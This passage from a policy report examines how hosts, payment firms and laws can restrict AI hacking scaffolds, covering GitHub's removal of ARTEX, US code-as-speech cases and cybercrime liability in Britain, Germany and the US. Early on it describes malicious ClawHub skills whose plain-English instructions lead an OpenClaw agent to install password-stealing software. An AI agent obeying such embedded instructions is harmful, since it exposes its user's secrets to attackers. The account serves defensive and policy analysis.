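Users had saved many of the files before they disappeared. In July, Maiberg found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where people had re-uploaded them in an organised effort. That is about a seventh of the Oxford total, although the two counts may not cover the same files, and neither includes copies on private computers. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Civitai still hosted old requests for models of particular people, along with many of the files other users had made to fulfil them.

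The ban probably made these models harder for curious people to find, but it made much less difference to anyone set on depicting a particular woman, because they could still make a new model from 20 pictures in 15 minutes.

### How far payment pressure reaches

Civitai was vulnerable to pressure from card processors because it was a start-up that sold memberships and its own site currency, mostly by card. GitHub belongs to one of the world's largest companies, so a card processor that threatened to leave would have far less influence over it. Most community scaffolds are free, so their developers have no sales for a processor to block.

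Paid scaffolds are easier to affect, but only if the seller is known. The seller of ARTEX PRO is unnamed and could take payment in cryptocurrency. A company like ThreatBook depends more on ordinary banking, but this kind of seller is also the most likely to check its customers voluntarily.

Pressure from payment companies can also affect work beyond its original target. In July 2025 the game store itch.io hid all of its adult content from search while it dealt with its payment companies, after campaigners had complained about games depicting sexual violence. Many of the hidden works were legal and had nothing to do with the complaint. Their creators had no practical way to appeal, because the decision depended on companies they had no contract with. Developers of legitimate security tools could face the same problem if card companies began to treat hacking software as a reputational risk.

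### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

Attackers also use hosting sites to reach scaffold users. OpenClaw's skills are folders of written instructions and sometimes code, and users can get them from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In February 2026 the company Koi Security examined the 2,857 skills then available there and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. It traced 335 of those to a single campaign.

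A skill that appeared to do something useful, such as tracking cryptocurrency prices, included instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords and other secrets from the user's computer. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, responded by letting users report skills, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that more than three people had reported. The project then arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, to scan new skills. Scanning can catch known malware, but it is less reliable against a skill whose harmful part is a plain-English instruction to download a file from elsewhere.

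ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes malicious installers outside the marketplace, on GitHub, that attackers had disguised as OpenClaw. It advises users to take add-ons only from trusted sources and to turn off automatic updates, since an add-on that was safe when installed can become malicious later. However, users who turn off updates will also miss fixes to legitimate add-ons.

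Plugin marketplaces have a much easier decision than GitHub had with ARTEX, because a plugin that secretly steals its user's passwords has no legitimate use. The victims are also the marketplace's own users, who can see the listing and report it. ARTEX's victims were banks and companies that had probably never visited its GitHub page, and the people who did visit it generally wanted it to stay.

### Attackers, defenders and the timing of removal

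Removal mainly stops people who are not trying very hard to find a scaffold. Someone browsing GitHub for a hacking scaffold will not see a removed one in its search results or lists of popular projects. Removal can also discourage a developer from continuing, as it apparently did with Wand-Enhancer, so users miss later improvements and fixes. It can also reduce any income the project earns.

A host that removes a scaffold cannot disable the copies already on other people's computers. Model providers can limit the model calls those copies make, but only for users who depend on a provider.

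Security professionals object that removing code hurts them more than it hurts attackers. In *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, Tenable urged Microsoft in 2021 to delete every provision that would let GitHub restrict dual-use content. Tenable argued that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage while attackers are widely exploiting a flaw. Criminals can share code privately, but a company's security team may be forbidden to download it from disreputable sources.

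In the Exchange case, Hutchins replied that a ready-made attack also helps people who could not have built one, and that thousands of organisations needed more time. Tenable's argument applies better to groups with private sources of code, and Hutchins's to amateurs and latecomers. GitHub prefers requiring a login to removing the code, which is a sensible response to both arguments because logging in takes a professional about a minute.

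Well-equipped defenders apparently lost little when ARTEX was withdrawn. ReversingLabs still found enough copies to work out how to detect them, and the Dutch cybersecurity agency still published its laboratory test. Independent testers and students lost more, because they are less able to check whether a stranger's copy is safe. A host that removes a scaffold could reduce that loss by giving vetted researchers access to a verified copy.

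Timing probably matters more than whether a host requires a login or removes the code. ARTEX was still rare in August 2026, so few other copies would have weakened a restriction imposed then. GitHub would have needed evidence of abuse to act that early. The South Korean attackers' open folders already contained such evidence, but CrowdStrike did not publish it until October. To act in time, a host needs security companies to share such findings privately within days, well before publishing a report.

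## Laws against publishing code and designs

A government can forbid someone to publish a scaffold even if GitHub is willing to host it. Governments have two main legal tools for this, export controls and direct bans. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They can cover posting code online, because people in other countries can read a public website. Direct bans make it an offence to distribute certain files, either to anyone or to people who lack a particular licence.

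In the United States, both tools face the objection that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Judges first decide whether the amendment covers the code. If it does, they decide whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it, so a court can accept that code is speech and still uphold the restriction. The main rulings concern encryption, software for copying DVDs, and files for printing guns.

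### Encryption and licences to publish

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government wanted to slow its spread abroad, because foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their communications. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department.

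*Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), a federal appeals court opinion, explains that export rules were much stricter for encryption than for other software. Posting encryption code on a website counted as exporting it unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out. An author could export the code on paper without a licence but needed one to export it on a floppy disk. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that a scanner could easily read. It criminally investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for publishing encryption software on the internet.

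While a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper, in source code (the form of a program that people write and read) and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that the paper was exempt.

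The appeals court ruled for him in May 1999 by two votes to one. The rules were a prior restraint, meaning that authors needed official permission before they could publish, and US courts presume that such systems are unconstitutional. Judge Fletcher found three faults:

- Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no more specific criteria.
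- The process had no firm end. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline.
- An applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the final decision.

These faults mattered only if the rules restricted expression. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling its user anything. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros the machine uses. People also read source code, and cryptographers used it to state their methods precisely and let colleagues test them. She rejected the idea that "one drop" of function could cancel the protection for everything else in the code.

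Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but he thought most people who obtain encryption code want to protect their messages. He considered the code a tool for building an encryption machine, and he thought a rule about exporting tools was not aimed at speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

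Bernstein's case was easier than one about a finished product would have been. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and, in the form he submitted, could not encrypt anything because it lacked a necessary component. The majority also ruled narrowly. It did not hold that all software is expressive, took no position on object code, and did not decide whether the government could restrict encryption code under a law with clear criteria and prompt court review.

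On 30 September 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Hug, 1999) ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion. Judges still discuss that opinion's reasoning, but it does not bind any court.

### Junger and the rules of 2000

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

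In April 2000 a different appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He would consider the code's function only when judging the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". National security could justify a restriction, but the evidence before him did not settle whether it did in this case.

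The government had relaxed the rules in January 2000, before Martin ruled, so he sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new version. The new rules also came out before the rehearing in Bernstein's case, which went back to a lower court too. Neither appeals court decided whether the new rules were constitutional.

The new rules only partly relaxed export controls on encryption. Brausch (2016) writes in the case summary *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that they loosened control of open-source encryption. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported that the government no longer wanted researchers to get a licence for every viewer, but still wanted them to submit encryption items to the Commerce Department for approval. Martin noted that most encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence and that posting it online could still count as an export.

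Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he considered even the new rules too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them. He said officials did not want an email every time researchers working together at a conference changed an algorithm. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), the judge relied on these promises and dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the rules themselves. She wrote that Bernstein could return if the government threatened to enforce them against him.

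This case shows how a broad definition can affect defenders. Researchers who develop and test encryption are trying to make communications safer, yet the rules covered their everyday work, and they had to rely on officials' promise to leave them alone. The threat of enforcement had already changed behaviour. Fletcher cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software companies said they had a strong incentive not to criticise the export rules in public, because the same officials ruled on their export applications.

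### A law that survived

In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld a restriction on it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* concerned a man who had posted a program for unlocking the encryption on DVDs. US copyright law bans trafficking in such programs. The court presumed that both source code and object code were protected when one programmer used them to communicate with another. But it held that the ban applied to the program because of what the program made a computer do, and that this ability was not speech.

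*Corley* may be a better guide to scaffolds than the encryption cases. The program worked as soon as someone ran it, and many people had no interest in how it worked. The law was also a fixed prohibition that left no licensing decisions to officials, so the faults that Fletcher found in the export rules did not arise.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, first published designs for printable gun parts online in 2012 and 2013, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company briefly published its files again in 2018, until New Jersey's attorney general told it to stop making them available to the state's residents. He argued that publishing the files broke state laws on public nuisance and negligence, and he urged the company's internet providers to stop serving it.

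The company took the files offline by the end of July 2018, but from August to November it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November New Jersey made it a serious crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun component. The offence covers free files as well as paid ones, and includes sharing, displaying or advertising them. In 2020 the company put its files back online with a screening system that blocks everyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

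Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued New Jersey in Texas in July 2018. The courts spent much of the next eight years deciding where to hear the case. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey in 2021. A year later the appeals court for Texas held that the transfer was wrong and had the judge ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused three times. It dismissed the claims in September 2023.

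On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, upheld the dismissal. Judge Krause's opinion, reprinted in full in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), rejected *Junger*'s approach of treating all source code as speech from the start. Krause reasoned that code, unlike a musical score, can have a purely practical use. She added that robbing a bank is not speech, even though it may be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one. Anyone claiming First Amendment protection for their code must therefore show that the use in question expresses or communicates ideas.

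The court listed five things to consider: what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, calls this a new test and a significant contribution to the law.

The court did not decide whether gun files pass the test, or whether the ban would survive if they did count as speech. It dismissed the case because the company's complaint had not explained which of its files the New Jersey law covered, how people used them, or what ideas they conveyed. The company had declined the lower court's offer to let it add these details.

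Everytown Law, which campaigns for gun control, wrote that the ruling confirmed that states may restrict files designed for printing guns at home without a licence. That goes too far, since the court never examined New Jersey's reasons for the ban. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) is closer to what the court wrote. It emphasised that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code, provided that judges found it expressive enough.

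Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to review the Third Circuit's decision. It argues that the decision conflicts with *Junger*, and that courts should consider code's function only when weighing the government's reasons. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but filed a response on 25 November after the court requested one, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket, *No. 26-184* (2026). As of early December, the court had not announced whether it would take the case.

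The files have spread widely. Defense Distributed says they were downloaded millions of times after its early releases. That figure does not show how many people printed a gun, since one person can download many files and never use them. Other publishers have also appeared. In February 2026 California sued one of them, a group called Gatalog, and several people connected with it for distributing gun code. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Sues Florida Company Over ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprints* (2026) reported that state prosecutors had used Gatalog's code to build a working handgun.

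Lieb (2026) reported in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that about a third of US states have banned or regulated homemade guns without serial numbers. New York has gone further with a law that could require 3D printers to block gun designs. This suggests that legislators do not expect laws against makers and publishers to be enough.

### Is a scaffold speech or a tool?

The answer would probably depend on which court heard the case. Under *Junger*, a scaffold's source code would be speech because programmers can read it and learn from it. The Third Circuit would want evidence of how people use it, and might treat the source code differently from a package that is ready to run. The likely answers to its five questions are:

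| Question | Source code on GitHub | Ready-to-run package |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of code is it? | Text that programmers can read | Files prepared for a computer |
| How do people use it? | Some study or change it, while others only run it | Nearly everyone runs it |
| Who is communicating with whom? | The author with other programmers, and with a model | The author with a computer and a model |
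| What is it for? | Running agents, and perhaps demonstrating a design | Running agents |
| What does it communicate? | How to divide a task and check the results | Little, apart from any documentation |

It is unclear whether prompts are protected speech. Many scaffolds contain a lot of plain English that tells a model what to do, and OpenClaw's skills can consist entirely of such text. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher thought that English instructions deserved protection even more clearly than source code did. But Bernstein wrote his instructions for people, while prompts are written mainly for models, and the court in *Corley* held that communication with a computer is never protected speech. A court would have to decide whether that rule covers text that any English speaker can also read and learn from.

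Krause also wrote that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. A legislator might cite this to defend a ban on hacking scaffolds. But professional testers use hacking scaffolds with their clients' permission, while ransomware has hardly any legitimate use, so a scaffold's author could argue that a complete ban restricts too much.

If a court treated a scaffold as speech, the government would need to justify restricting it. The government could easily show that the harm from ARTEX was real, but it would find it much harder to show that a ban would reduce that harm, because so many copies and rival scaffolds were already in circulation. A ban would have the best chance of working before publication, but the government would then have to predict the harm, because nobody would yet have used the scaffold in an attack.

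Requiring authors to get a licence before publishing would avoid the problem of copies, but Fletcher found this kind of system unconstitutional. To have a chance in court, a licensing system would need specific criteria, short deadlines and quick judicial review. Officials would also have to assess many harmless projects. The courts have suggested an exception for publications that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. A hacking scaffold would rarely qualify, because the damage depends on what other people later decide to do with it.

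### Export control and published software

Export rules do not always apply to code that anyone can download. Under the US rules in force in 1999, authors could export ordinary software without a licence once it was publicly available. The rules also exempted fundamental research and software already available from foreign sources. None of these exemptions applied to encryption. A scaffold published on GitHub would probably have qualified for the public availability exemption, unless the government treated it like encryption.

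This kind of exemption would put a heavier burden on more cautious sellers. A company that sells a closed hacking scaffold only to customers it has checked may need an export licence, while a developer who gives a similar scaffold to everyone needs none. Under such rules, ThreatBook's change from an open version of CyberStrikeAI to a closed one would make the exempt product a controlled one.

A government could exclude hacking scaffolds from the exemption, as the United States did with encryption. It would then have to defend a licensing system for publication, and either explain why it allowed the same code in a printed book or restrict the book too. Treating paper and disk differently made some sense in the 1990s, when typing in a long program took days. A model can now turn a photographed page into working code within minutes, so an exemption for print would be a much larger loophole.

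### Defining a hacking scaffold

New Jersey's law is fairly precise because it specifies both a type of file and a physical result. It covers digital models and similar instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or part of one. Defense Distributed argued that the law's phrase "may be used" was too vague, since one programmer might be able to use a file that is useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed, holding that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, even if sometimes a difficult one, and that the file's other uses do not matter.

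Similar wording would be far too broad for scaffolds. A law against any scaffold that "may be used" to break into a computer would cover nearly every agent that can run commands, including OpenClaw and many ordinary programming tools. One of these is Claude Code, which most of the attackers banned by Anthropic had used. A file for printing a gun component usually has few other uses, but a scaffold that can search files, run programs and correct its mistakes is useful for many kinds of work.

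A narrower law could cover scaffolds designed mainly for intrusion. Courts could judge this from built-in exploits, prompts about taking over systems, and the author's description of the project. The law would cover ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI but not OpenClaw. It would also cover the tools that defenders use to test their own networks, because those tools have to do what an attacker does, so it would need an exemption for authorised testing.

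New Jersey deals with a similar problem by exempting recipients who hold a gun manufacturer's licence. A scaffold law could similarly exempt registered testing companies, but students, volunteers and independent researchers would then need a way to register. Without one, the law would mostly deny scaffolds to the defenders with the fewest resources. The law would also be impossible to follow on an open code host unless the host checked who downloaded the code.

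Authors could also avoid the definition by dividing a project. One person could publish a general scaffold, and another could publish prompts and connections to existing security tools. Neither part would be a complete hacking scaffold, but users could combine them in a few minutes. Bernstein used the same idea in the 1990s. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is very hard to reverse. He designed Snuffle to turn a hash function into an encryption system, and left the hash function out of the code he submitted. He wanted to show that the legal distinction between encryption and hash functions was absurd.

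Legislators could respond by banning the separate parts as well, but the law would then cover general scaffolds and ordinary security advice again. A better compromise may be to cover only complete packages that someone with little skill can run against a target. This would miss skilled attackers, who can assemble the parts themselves, but it would cover the products most likely to help unskilled ones.

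### Authors in other places

A law is easiest to enforce against an author who lives where it applies. Even within one country, enforcement against an author elsewhere can be delayed for years, as it was in New Jersey's dispute with a Texas company. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that New Jersey's attorney general had to answer the company's lawsuit in Texas because he had aimed his enforcement at its business there. A state that pursues an out-of-state publisher may therefore have to defend its law in the publisher's home courts.

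California's suit has led to a similar dispute. One defendant, Alexander Holladay, runs the Florida company CTRLPew and has not visited California since 2008, according to *CTRL+PEW Sues California in Federal Court Over 3D-Printed Gun Files* (2026), from the gun-rights outlet AmmoLand. He could face a share of penalties that may reach $7,875,000. He and his company sued the Californian officials in a federal court in Florida. Later in February, the judge refused to grant them temporary protection, finding the Third Circuit's five questions persuasive and the facts in the complaint too few to answer them.

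These cases also show that a state can change a publisher's behaviour without shutting it down. Defense Distributed still screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey, because it is an identifiable company that wants to stay in business. Screening works less well once a file has left the company, since a customer in another state can pass it on.

Laws against publishing are much harder to enforce when the author is in another country. A US court could order ARTEX's author, reportedly a Chinese engineer, to stop publishing, but it would probably need help from Chinese authorities to enforce the order, and they might see no reason to give it. US export controls would also be of little use, because they are meant to stop things from leaving the United States, and ARTEX came from abroad. China could control the export of such scaffolds, but its rules would not bind an author in Texas.

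A national law could still affect foreign code through companies and people within the country. A US ban could require GitHub to remove ARTEX and its forks, regardless of who wrote them, and would give GitHub a legal incentive to act quickly, as copyright law already does. New Jersey tried something similar in 2018 when it approached Defense Distributed's internet providers. A ban could also apply to Americans who publish their own copies or translations. Removal would have to be fast, because an order would be much less effective once users had moved the code to a host in another country.

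## Liability of toolmakers and users

A country can let anyone publish a scaffold and still punish people who use it to break into computers, or who supply it to a customer they know will do so. This avoids many of the difficulties of banning publication, because prosecutors have to prove what a particular person did, knew and intended. But liability usually arises after an attack, so it prevents harm mainly by deterring later authors and users. Victims can also sue for compensation, though they would probably recover little from an unpaid author who lives abroad.

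### People who use the tools

Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in most countries, whichever tool the intruder uses. In July 2026 a London court sentenced Owen Flowers, 19, and Thalha Jubair, 20, to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack caused an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. The investigation took nearly two years and involved the FBI, Europol and the Australian police. Flowers, who was 17 when police arrested him, broke his bail conditions twice during that time.

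Investigators cannot put this much work into every attack if scaffolds make attacks easy to carry out. The British government plans to introduce cybercrime risk orders in late 2027 or early 2028, which could restrict suspects' activities before there is enough evidence to charge them. The security consultant Adam Pilton told Poireault that people under these orders would be skilled enough to fool most officers.

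A user who asks an agent to break into a computer is not excused because the agent acts independently. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that an intruder need not have any particular program or data in mind. Someone who tells an agent to break into the systems of any company on a list could therefore be guilty without knowing which company it will choose. But the basic offence requires the user to know that the access is unauthorised, and recklessness is not enough. It would be much harder to convict someone who gave a general-purpose agent a harmless task and later found that it had broken into a server to complete it.

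### Britain's test for supplying a tool

The 2001 Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalise supplying programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the supplier intends them to be used that way. It exempts authorised testing. Countries have written this into their laws in different ways that affect scaffold authors' liability.

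Britain added section 3A to its Computer Misuse Act in 2006. The current text, *Computer misuse offences*, applies to any "article", including any program or data in electronic form, so it could cover a scaffold or even a file of prompts. It creates three offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article, intending that someone use it in a computer crime;
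- supplying or offering an article, believing that it is likely to be used in one;
- obtaining an article in order to use it in a computer crime or to supply it for one.

The offence of supplying an article believing it is likely to be used for crime is the greatest risk for someone who publishes a scaffold openly, because it does not require a criminal purpose. The Act does not define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Supplying it only to vetted security professionals looks better than posting it openly. Prosecutors also consider whether the article was made solely for crime, whether it has many legitimate users, and whether it is sold through legitimate channels.

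Suspicion is not enough for a conviction. According to the official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006* (2006), which introduced the offence, a person who supplies many copies must have held the belief about one or more particular copies, and believing that some proportion will be misused is not enough. This helps an author who knows that thousands of anonymous downloaders probably include criminals but cannot tell which ones they are.

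A supplier who deals with customers directly is easier to prosecute. Adam Mudd, a British teenager, wrote a program that knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic. He used it himself and took about £250,000 from customers, who launched most of its 1.7 million attacks. He admitted offences under other sections of the Act. In 2017 an appeal court reduced his sentence from two years to 21 months.

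### Germany's test of purpose

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, makes it a crime to prepare for data theft or interception by producing, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence is now two years. Security professionals feared that the law covered their ordinary tools, and the head of a security company, a university teacher and a computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

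In May 2009 the court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible because the law did not cover what they were doing. It held that the offence covers only programs developed or modified with the intention that they be used for crime. There must also be outward evidence of that intention, for example in the program's design or in advertising plainly aimed at criminals. Dual-use programs that are merely suitable for crime are therefore outside the offence. The court added that a tester who obtains real malware for authorised work is not preparing a crime.

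German law protects scaffold authors more than British law does. In Britain, an author could break the law by supplying a dual-use scaffold to someone they believe is likely to misuse it. In Germany, section 202c would not cover the same scaffold, but the author could still be guilty of assisting a particular attack under the general rules on aiding crimes.

### Conspiracy and assistance in the United States

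US prosecutors rely mainly on general rules about people who help others commit crimes. A person who aids an intrusion is as guilty as the intruder. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that aiding a crime requires an act that furthers it and an intention to help bring it about. Conspiracy requires an agreement, which prosecutors can prove from behaviour.

Two Supreme Court cases show when a supplier can be convicted of conspiring with a customer. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the court refused to treat people who sold sugar and other supplies to illegal distillers as conspirators, because there was no evidence that they knew of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than his practice could have needed. Morphine was a restricted drug, and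 the company had kept encouraging him to order more. An author who posts a scaffold and never hears from its users is closer to the sugar sellers than to the morphine company, but the reverse is true of an author who helps a regular customer with successive break-ins.

### NanoCore and its buyers

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, which let its user control another computer remotely, and sold it for about $25. Legitimate companies sell such software to IT departments, and Huddleston at first claimed that NanoCore was a cheap version for schools, small businesses and parents. But it could also steal passwords, record what people typed and secretly switch on their webcams.

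NanoCore's developer advertised it on HackForums, a website popular with aspiring criminals. When customers there openly discussed spying on people, he sometimes disabled their copies. He later cited this as evidence of good faith, but it also showed that he knew some of his buyers wanted to spy on people.

The FBI arrested Huddleston in 2017, but prosecutors did not accuse him of breaking into any computer himself. He pleaded guilty that July to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and admitted selling NanoCore to people he knew intended to use it maliciously. Customers had used it to infect, or try to infect, more than 100,000 computers. He also admitted that Net Seal, his program for managing software licences, had helped another man distribute a keylogger (a program that records typing) to 3,000 people. Net Seal had no hacking features, so his liability for it depended only on whom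 he had helped and what he knew. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

Because Huddleston pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether NanoCore's features and his advertising would have been enough to convict him without his admissions. Cracked copies were already circulating by the time he was convicted, and the program remained in use. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies listed it among the most common malware of 2021.

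### Tornado Cash, from code to service

Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, makes it harder to trace payments in the cryptocurrency Ether. Users deposit fixed amounts into a shared pool. They can later withdraw the money to a new address by proving mathematically that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, manage the pools. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their ability to change the main contracts.

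In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said Tornado Cash had laundered more than $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law let the Treasury block property, and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

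That ruling did not protect the developers from prosecution. Roman Storm, one of the three founders, went on trial in New York in July 2025 on charges of conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. His lawyers argued that he had written privacy software and could not control the pools or stop thieves from using them. Prosecutors emphasized that, after learning about the thefts, he and his partners had continued to maintain the website through which most people used the pools, pay to keep it running and profit from a related token.

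On 6 August the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Prosecutors had dropped the accusation that the business failed to register and argued instead that Storm knew the business was transmitting the proceeds of crime. He asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors requested a second trial on the undecided charges. In May 2024, a Dutch court had convicted Storm's co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

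Running a service can give prosecutors evidence that publishing code may not. An operator makes repeated decisions, often receives income and may be able to block a customer. Each decision to continue after a warning is easier to characterise as help than a single upload made before anyone has misused the code. The operator of Bitcoin Fog, an older service for mixing bitcoin payments, could less easily present himself as only the author of code. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals court found the forensic evidence reliable enough to link the operator, Roman Sterlingov, to the service.

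Storm's conviction is an uncertain precedent for scaffolds. Hacking software has no equivalent of money-transmission law, and the jury did not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. A scaffold author who only publishes code has a stronger defence than Storm did, but one who runs attack agents on rented servers for paying customers probably has a weaker one, because the attacks would pass through servers the author controls.

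### What a victim would have to prove

A bank that lost data to an ARTEX user could try to sue the scaffold's author for negligence. In both English and American law, it would broadly have to prove four things:

1. Duty. The author owed the bank a legal duty to take care. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes, although there are exceptions for those who control the criminal or create a particular danger.
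2. Breach. A reasonable author would have acted differently, perhaps by giving defenders early access or removing the most dangerous functions. There is no settled professional standard for publishing hacking scaffolds.
3. Causation. The loss would not have happened without the scaffold, and the attacker's deliberate crime does not break the legal connection. This would be difficult to prove when similar scaffolds were freely available.
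4. Recoverable loss. Courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, which may account for most of the cost of an intrusion.

A claim that the author knowingly assisted the attack would avoid some of these problems, but the plaintiff would have to prove the author's state of mind. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to hold American gunmakers responsible for supplying drug cartels through careless dealers. Mexico had alleged that the companies knew some dealers were breaking the law, but the court considered this too remote from helping with particular crimes.

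A disclaimer would not necessarily defeat the bank's claim. Open-source licences such as ARTEX's AGPL disclaim warranties and liability, but the bank never accepted those terms. A notice limiting the scaffold to authorised testing may help show that the author did not intend crime, but it is weak evidence if the author knew that particular users were ignoring it.

### Product liability and free software

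Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of negligence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. It applies to products placed on the market after that date.

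The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a scaffold and asks for nothing in return is exempt. The directive applies if the hobbyist charges for the software. It can also apply if the hobbyist takes users' personal data in exchange, unless the data are used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a hobbyist's free scaffold into a commercial product, the company, not the hobbyist, is responsible for defects in that component.

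Even someone who sells a hacking scaffold would seldom be liable to an attacker's victims. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a scaffold that breaks into a server may be working exactly as designed. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property, and destroyed or corrupted data that they do not use professionally. A bank could not claim, and its customers could not claim merely because an intruder had copied their personal information.

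The directive is more useful to people who use scaffolds. If a paid household agent malfunctioned and erased its owner's family photographs, the owner could claim for the lost data. People whose insecure devices are attacked may also have a claim against the manufacturer, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules cover defects caused by missing security updates. This liability encourages manufacturers to fix weaknesses, which would help protect devices whichever scaffold an attacker uses.

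Britain may move in the same direction. The *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) of the Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser, include the question of whether software is a "product". The Commission's consultation is open until 14 January 2027 and includes a proposal to cover software and AI systems (Law Commission, *Product liability*). The government has also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin notes that similar American proposals stalled over how to define the standard of care, and expects opposition from the software industry.

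### Three kinds of scaffold author

An author who publishes a hacking scaffold for authorised testing and withdraws it soon after the first reports of abuse is unlikely to be convicted under any of the three countries' laws. Prosecutors would have to prove what the author believed before the reports, which is difficult without messages to criminal users. Withdrawal cannot undo an offence already committed, but it supports the author's account. If the scaffold is free, it also falls outside the EU directive.

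Someone who keeps distributing a copy after an FBI warning is in a weaker legal position, especially in Britain. The distributor now knows about the attacks, and every new download could be a separate act of supply. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the distributor believed particular copies were likely to be used in an offence. The distributor could argue that many downloaders are researchers, and scans of exposed consoles cannot disprove that. In Germany, redistribution alone would not turn a dual-use scaffold into one made for crime, but changing it for attackers or advertising it to them might. American prosecutors would want evidence that the distributor meant to help someone break in.

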